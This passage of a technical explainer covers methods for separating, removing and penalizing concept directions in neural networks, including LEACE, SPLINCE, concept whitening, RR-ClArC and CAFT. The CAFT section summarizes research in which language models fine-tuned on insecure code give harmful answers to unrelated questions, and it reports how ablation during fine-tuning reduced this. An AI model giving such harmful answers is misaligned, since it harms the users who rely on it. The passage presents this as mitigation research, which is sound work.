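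Preserving the task's pattern doesn't necessarily preserve the information needed for the task. Holstege and colleagues prove that all methods that remove the same directions lead to the same predictions if the last linear layer is refit without regularization. SPLINCE can therefore beat LEACE only if the last layer stays frozen or is refit with a penalty on large weights.

SPLINCE doesn't always help with a frozen layer either. In the two-concept model, it also gives an accuracy of 69.0% on B. Guarding A weakens the signal for B, and SPLINCE compensates by amplifying what remains. The new component along u_B is 1.56 times the old one, minus 0.94 times the old component along u_A. This restores the average gap between images with and without B to its original size, but adds so much noise that B is no easier to recognise.

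Holstege and colleagues found a similar exaggeration on CelebA. They selected 10,000 photographs so that the labels for smiling and glasses usually agreed, then removed smiling from the raw pixels while preserving glasses. The edit tended to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for people without them.

They also tried to remove gender stereotypes about professions from three Llama language models while keeping factual gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". The table gives the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" change when the factual score rises by one unit.

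| Model | Original | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

Both methods greatly reduced the effect of stereotypes. SPLINCE always kept more of the factual effect than LEACE, but in both Llama 2 models it overshot the original value and ended up further from it than LEACE did. This overshoot is also a side effect if the aim is to leave factual gender unchanged.

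The best evidence for SPLINCE comes from classifying biographies and toxic comments after refitting the last layer with regularization. When the task and the concept were strongly correlated in training, SPLINCE was more accurate than LEACE on a balanced test set, both overall and in the worst-performing group. Holstege and colleagues note that SPLINCE can distort representations and sometimes fails in a network's middle layers.

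### Auditing an edit

The first check is whether the edit worked. After a projection, every image has the same score along v, so that score will have an AUROC of 0.5 even if the concept is still easy to detect. A new probe trained on the edited activations is a better test. With paired images, an analyst can also calculate steering disparity. For insertions, an analyst can use an independent attribute classifier to count how many edited images now show the concept. Comparisons between directions should use step sizes with the same effect on the target, because a weaker edit will usually have fewer side effects.

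The next step is to score all the other concepts before and after the edit. The orthogonalized directions are unsuitable for this because moving an activation along one doesn't change its score on the others. Balanced data or separately trained classifiers give more independent scores. If the edit adds the same vector to every activation, the useful measure is how far the average score moves, in standard deviations. AUROC won't change for any linear score, because the addition shifts every image's score equally and leaves their ranking the same. It also helps to leave a few attributes out of the orthogonalization and check whether their scores move.

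Evaluations should measure task accuracy separately on images with and without the concept. In the two-concept model, P-ClArC looked nearly harmless on images without A, where accuracy was 83.1%, but accuracy on images with A was only 48.5%. Collateral damage covers only images without A. Accuracy for each class also matters. Only 13% of CelebA's test photographs show blond hair, so a network that could no longer recognise it could still be 87% accurate.

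The final measure is the total change, calculated as the average squared distance between the original and edited activations, divided by their total variance. A large edit can produce activations unlike any the later layers received in training, even if none of the listed concepts changes much. A random edit of the same size shows how much harm to expect from the disturbance alone.

Belrose and colleagues used a similar control when they removed part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B, but they matched the number of dimensions instead of the distance. Removing random directions left the model's prediction error at 0.69 bits per byte, while LEACE raised it to 1.73. Spectral attribute removal, which also guards the concept but doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates, raised it to 3.24. Most of the additional error over LEACE probably comes from damage to other information,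 so an analyst who tried only spectral attribute removal would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

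## Changing the network instead of the concept directions

If a network treats a collar as evidence against blond hair, orthogonalizing the analyst's vectors won't change that. The analyst can instead edit the activations every time the network runs, as in the previous section, or change the weights through training.

Training changes the activations, so directions estimated beforehand no longer match the network. If the network's "necktie" direction turns by 60°, the old vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with the new direction. The analyst has to estimate the directions again or freeze the layers that produce the activations.

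Changing the network can also reduce task accuracy, because training changes the weights that classify the images. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains vision transformers to rely on image regions that match the outlines of relevant concepts. With that objective alone, the regions matched well but accuracy dropped severely, so the method adds a loss that keeps the predictions close to those of the original model.

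### Building separation into a layer

Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale each coordinate of the activations to a standard mean and spread. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, replaced one of these layers with a layer that also separates concepts. It works in two steps:

1. *Whitening* computes W(a − μ), where μ is the mean activation and W satisfies WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, with Σ the covariance of the activations. The new coordinates all have variance 1 and are uncorrelated.
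2. *Rotation* lines up the axes with concepts. Let m_j be the average whitened activation of example images for concept j. The layer looks for orthogonal axes q_j of length 1 that maximize the sum of q_j·m_j over all concepts. Rotating whitened activations keeps them white, so this step doesn't undo the first.

Training alternates between the two goals. Ordinary batches train the network on its task, and after every 20 batches the concept images update the axes. A pretrained network needs only about one extra pass through the training data.

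If each activation is a single vector, symmetric orthogonalization of the vectors m_j solves the rotation step exactly. Concept whitening therefore changes the network's coordinates in much the same way that Löwdin's method changes an analyst's vectors. In convolutional layers, the correspondence is only approximate because Chen and colleagues first pool the activations over image positions.

Accuracy changed by between −0.6 and +0.2 percentage points across four networks tested on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, with three concepts at a time, such as "bed" and "person". In a separate test with seven concepts, the average cosine between images of different concepts fell from about 0.74 to 0.05. The cosine stayed at about 0.74 in a network trained with an extra loss for classifying the concepts, so learning to detect concepts did not make them orthogonal.

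Part of the drop to 0.05 comes from a change of origin, so it isn't comparable to the cosines between concept directions in earlier sections. For example, two photographs with activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), changes the cosine to −1 but leaves the difference between the activations the same. Chen and colleagues name off-centre activations as one reason unrelated concepts look similar in ordinary networks. Pattern directions don't have this problem, because subtracting one mean from another cancels any common offset.

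Whitening also requires uncorrelated scores, which orthogonal directions don't guarantee. In the two-concept model, where the labels correlate at 0.6 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the scores along the orthogonal directions u_A and u_B still correlate at 0.30. This correlation is correct because the concepts do occur together, but whitening removes it. If the network keeps u_A and u_B where they are, the whitened layer's axis for A corresponds to u_A + 0.15·u_B in the original coordinates. This is much closer to u_A than the pattern u_A + 0.6·u_B is, but it still contains some of B.

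Chen and colleagues acknowledge that complete decorrelation may be too strict for concepts like "airplane" and "sky". They suggest grouping related concepts into topics, keeping the topics uncorrelated and allowing correlation within each one. In CelebA, "goatee" and "beard" could share a topic, but "Male" would be harder to place because it correlates with many kinds of attributes.

### Penalizing correlation during training

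A penalty can reduce correlation without forcing it to zero. Di Salvo, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Vertical Fusion*, added one to a small network that combines activations from all the layers of a frozen vision transformer. The small network compresses them into 256 numbers and classifies the image from those. Its loss is

L = L_task + λ·(mean of R_ij² over all i ≠ j)

where R_ij is the correlation between coordinates i and j across a batch of images. They compared λ = 0 with seven values from 0.2 to 10 on 16 datasets. The table gives the average accuracy and the accuracy on a dataset of aircraft models, which varied most.

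| Setting | All 16 datasets | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 91.2% | 78.1% |
| Worst λ for each dataset | 91.0% | 75.9% |
| Mean over the seven values | 91.3% | 78.4% |
| Best λ for each dataset | 91.5% | 79.6% |

At λ = 2, the mean squared correlation fell, on average, to a quarter of its value without the penalty. Decorrelation therefore did almost no harm here, but its benefit was also small. The 91.5% figure depends on picking the best λ for each dataset after seeing the test results, and the best of seven noisy runs would often beat a single baseline by chance, so the mean gain of 0.1 points is a fairer summary.

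These results don't show that named concepts can be separated without a trade-off, because the penalty acts on latent coordinates that no one assigned to concepts. In the two-concept model, whitening makes all the coordinates uncorrelated but only reduces the cosine between the patterns of A and B from 0.88 to 0.79. Concept whitening deals with this in its rotation step, which *Vertical Fusion* lacks.

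Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel (2026), in *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning*, come closer to separating named concepts. Their model is a concept bottleneck, which predicts concepts first and then solves its task using only those predictions. It reserves a block of latent coordinates for each category, such as shape or colour, and its loss combines three terms:

L = L_reconstruction + λ₁·L_concept + λ₂·L_orth

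The first term rewards reconstructing the input and the second rewards predicting the concept labels, which the model can learn from as little as 1% of the training data. L_orth penalizes correlation between the blocks, and the training procedure adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ automatically. The penalty builds in a prior assumption that the categories are independent, which is reasonable for shape and colour but would be false for mustaches and gender.

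Erogullari and colleagues proposed a more direct combination as future work, in which the network is trained with their orthogonality loss. No paper appears to have done this as of October 2026, although one may have been missed. The most similar method is the penalty of Tiwari and colleagues, but it acts on correlations between coordinates instead of cosines between concept directions.

The two-concept model suggests that using ordinary pattern directions in this loss would be a mistake. When the network was frozen, the penalty could only move the analyst's vectors. During training, it can also move u_A and u_B. The patterns are u_A + ρ·u_B and u_B + ρ·u_A, and if both concepts keep length 1, these are orthogonal only when the cosine between u_A and u_B is

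s = −2ρ / (1 + ρ²)

With ρ = 0.6, this cosine is −0.88. A network that had stored the two concepts at right angles would have to store them in nearly opposite directions to satisfy the penalty. The distance between an image with both concepts and an image with neither would then fall from 2.83 to 0.97, making the two most common kinds of image hard for the network to tell apart.

Calculating the directions by joint regression or from balanced data would avoid this, because the penalty would then measure the angle between u_A and u_B themselves. The analyst would also have to update the directions throughout training as the activations change. Even then, the penalty would be unsuitable for pairs that should not be orthogonal.

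### Penalizing sensitivity to a direction

Someone who wants a network to ignore a concept doesn't need to change how it stores the concept. It is enough to change how the later layers respond. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, did this with a method called RR-ClArC. They freeze the network up to the layer where they estimated the concept direction h, so the direction stays valid, and fine-tune the remaining layers with the extra loss

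L_RR = (g·h)²

where g is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the activation. The product g·h is the rate at which the output changes for a small step along h, so the loss is zero when such a step has no effect.

Summing the outputs of several classes before taking the gradient would let a rise in one class cancel a fall in another. Dreyer and colleagues therefore multiply each class's output by a random +1 or −1 for each image. On average, the cross terms vanish and the loss equals the sum of the squared sensitivities, which cannot cancel each other.

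The loss can also apply to a single class. In one test, the network used a timestamp as a shortcut for recognising tench, a fish, but similar features were legitimate evidence for digital clocks. P-ClArC, which edits activations at inference time, lowered accuracy on classes like "digital clock". RR-ClArC could make the network ignore the timestamp only for the tench class, and it preserved accuracy on the other classes that P-ClArC had harmed.

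On CelebA, the networks had learned to use collars as evidence against blond hair. The table gives accuracy on a clean test set and then on photographs with collars. A-ClArC, an older method, adds the unwanted concept to every activation during fine-tuning so that the network learns to ignore it.

| Network | No correction | P-ClArC | A-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 93.7 / 82.8 | 56.6 / 60.8 | 93.0 / 90.4 | 93.6 / 92.6 |
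| ResNet18 | 96.8 / 58.3 | 96.5 / 64.4 | 96.1 / 62.9 | 95.8 / 75.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 96.6 / 58.3 | 96.8 / 55.0 | 96.7 / 60.6 | 92.0 / 77.6 |

Across these networks and three other datasets, RR-ClArC had the best accuracy on biased images in every case, with one tie. Most of the results support Dreyer and colleagues' claim that it did not significantly hurt accuracy on clean images, but EfficientNet lost 4.6 points on CelebA and 5.5 on skin lesions.

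They also report that the networks became less sensitive to the unwanted concept, as measured by Kim and colleagues' score. This is weaker evidence than the accuracies, because the score tests sensitivity to a concept direction, and the loss had trained the network to reduce that sensitivity. The network could still detect collars in some other way.

Dreyer and colleagues expect clean accuracy to suffer when the unwanted concept is entangled with useful ones. The two-concept model shows how. Let the task be to recognise B, with a linear last layer that also uses A as evidence. A penalty strong enough to remove all sensitivity to the chosen direction gives these accuracies:

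| Direction penalized | Correlated test set | Balanced test set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 81.2% |
| Pattern of A | 69.0% | 77.5% |
| True direction u_A | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Penalizing u_A removes the shortcut and lowers accuracy on the correlated test set by 2.4 points. Penalizing the pattern u_A + 0.6·u_B makes the network worse on both test sets. To ignore the pattern and still detect B, the network has to read along u_B − 0.6·u_A, so A counts as evidence against B. Projecting out the pattern at inference time also gives 69.0% accuracy, so training the last layer does not help if the direction is wrong.

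An analyst could therefore separate the concept directions first and use the corrected direction in L_RR. Dreyer and colleagues used ordinary pattern directions and didn't compare them with orthogonalized ones in their controlled tests.

Delzer and Bender later tested RR-ClArC and P-ClArC independently, with little data and very strong shortcuts. Methods based on explaining the network generally did better than other approaches. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds altered copies of training images to break the correlation, was the most consistent. Some of the methods tested require group labels, which record whether each image has the shortcut. Delzer and Bender ran these methods with both true labels and labels from an automated tool. The tool performed poorly when the features were complex or the groups very unequal, which limits the practical use of methods that need group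 labels.

### Blocking a direction during fine-tuning

RR-ClArC reduces a reliance that the network already has. Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT) tries to stop a language model from acquiring one while it learns a new task. kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, describe it as follows:

1. Find directions for concepts that the model shouldn't use. They did this either with principal component analysis of how ordinary fine-tuning changed the activations, or with sparse autoencoders. People then interpreted the candidate directions by reading the text that produced the highest or lowest values.
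2. Fine-tune the model while projecting these directions out of its activations.
3. Stop projecting and use the model normally.

The effect lasts after step 3, when the concept is back in the activations, partly because of how gradient descent changes the weights. Suppose a layer multiplies its input a by a weight matrix W. Plain gradient descent changes W by −η·δ·aᵀ at each update, where η is the learning rate and δ is the error signal at the layer's output. If the input no longer has a component along v, then aᵀv = 0, so fine-tuning can change the layer's response to other directions but not to v. This holds only approximately for common optimizers, because they rescale the updates for individual weights.

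By the same argument, CAFT can't remove a reliance on v that the network had before fine-tuning. Once the projection stops, the network can again respond to v as it did before.

The main test used models that learn to write insecure code and then give harmful answers to unrelated questions, a problem called emergent misalignment. With directions from principal component analysis, CAFT reduced the rate of misaligned answers by a factor of 18 for a Qwen model and 6 for a Mistral model, while both could still write insecure code. Less training doesn't explain the reduction, because models trained on fewer examples were much more misaligned at the same level of code vulnerability. Directions chosen by researchers worked better than random or top-ranked ones.

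kh4dien and colleagues warn that the blocked subspace may be "leaky", meaning that the model finds another way to use the concept. It could also learn a different unwanted behaviour that nobody thought to block. In one task, they couldn't isolate features for two related grammatical concepts, and CAFT failed.

### Gender in word embeddings

Word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, provided an early example of a concept surviving the removal of its direction. In early attempts to remove gender bias, researchers estimated a gender direction from pairs such as "he" and "she" and projected it out of words that should be neutral, such as most occupations. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that words which had leaned male or female before the projection still clustered by that leaning afterwards.

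This is what we should expect if gender correlates with many other features. Suppose an embedding stores gender and ten other concepts in orthogonal directions, each of the ten correlates with gender at 0.6, and they are otherwise independent. The noise again has a standard deviation of 1. After we remove the gender direction exactly, we can still guess gender correctly 70% of the time from one of the other concepts, and 93% of the time from the sum of all ten.

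OSCaR, a method by Dev, Li and colleagues (2020), separates two subspaces instead of deleting one. It rotates the occupation subspace until it is orthogonal to the gender subspace, and turns other words by smaller amounts depending on where they lie between the two. "He" and "she" therefore keep the difference in meaning that a model needs to understand pronouns. But OSCaR corrects only the overlap between these two subspaces, so in the example with ten concepts, making one of them orthogonal to gender would leave the other nine as informative as before.

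The same problem appeared in later work on language models. For example, refitting the profession classifier after applying LEACE brought back much of the gender gap.

CAFT had more success with a narrower goal. In one test, the model had to choose the pronoun that fitted the grammar of a sentence, but in all the training examples a stereotype about the person's profession also pointed to the correct answer. The test examples reversed the stereotype. The researchers found directions related to both gender and profession and blocked them during fine-tuning. In some cases across this and similar tasks, accuracy rose from near 0% to near 100%. This shows that the model learned the intended rule, which it can do without losing all information about gender.

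### Comparing the two routes

The table compares fine-tuning the analyst's vectors, as Erogullari and colleagues did, with the methods in this section.

| | Changing the vectors | Changing the network |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Optimizing 40 vectors on stored activations | Training on the task: about one epoch for concept whitening, 10 for RR-ClArC |
| Reversibility | Use the old vectors again | Restore a saved copy of the weights |
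| Data | Labels for the concepts | Usually concept labels as well as training data for the task |
| Task accuracy | Unchanged unless someone edits activations | Can rise or fall |
| Other concept directions | Stay valid | Need re-estimating wherever activations have moved |

Changing the network often adds little training time. RR-ClArC took about 20% longer than ordinary fine-tuning on VGG16, and concept whitening did not noticeably slow training. Getting the data can be harder, because an analyst may have a few hundred labelled photographs but no access to the images used to train the network. Without those images, it is difficult to check that the network still performs its original task well. CAFT doesn't need labelled examples of the unwanted concept, but it requires people to interpret the directions.

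Changing the concept vectors and changing the network also support different claims. After changing the vectors, an analyst can say that the necktie direction contains less of "mustache", if balanced data or a similar check confirms it, but learns nothing new about how the network uses neckties. After changing the network with RR-ClArC, the analyst can say that small steps along a particular direction hardly affect the output on the tested images. The network may still detect neckties through other directions or respond to larger changes, so showing that it no longer relies on neckties requires test images in which the presence of a necktie is independent of the correct answer.

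Changing the network also limits what the analyst can say about the original. Concept whitening produces a different network with similar accuracy and axes that are easier to interpret. If a company has already used a hair-colour classifier on a million photographs and wants to know whether neckties affected the results, the analyst can't find out from a retrained version. The analyst has to study the old weights, so the only option is to improve the vectors.
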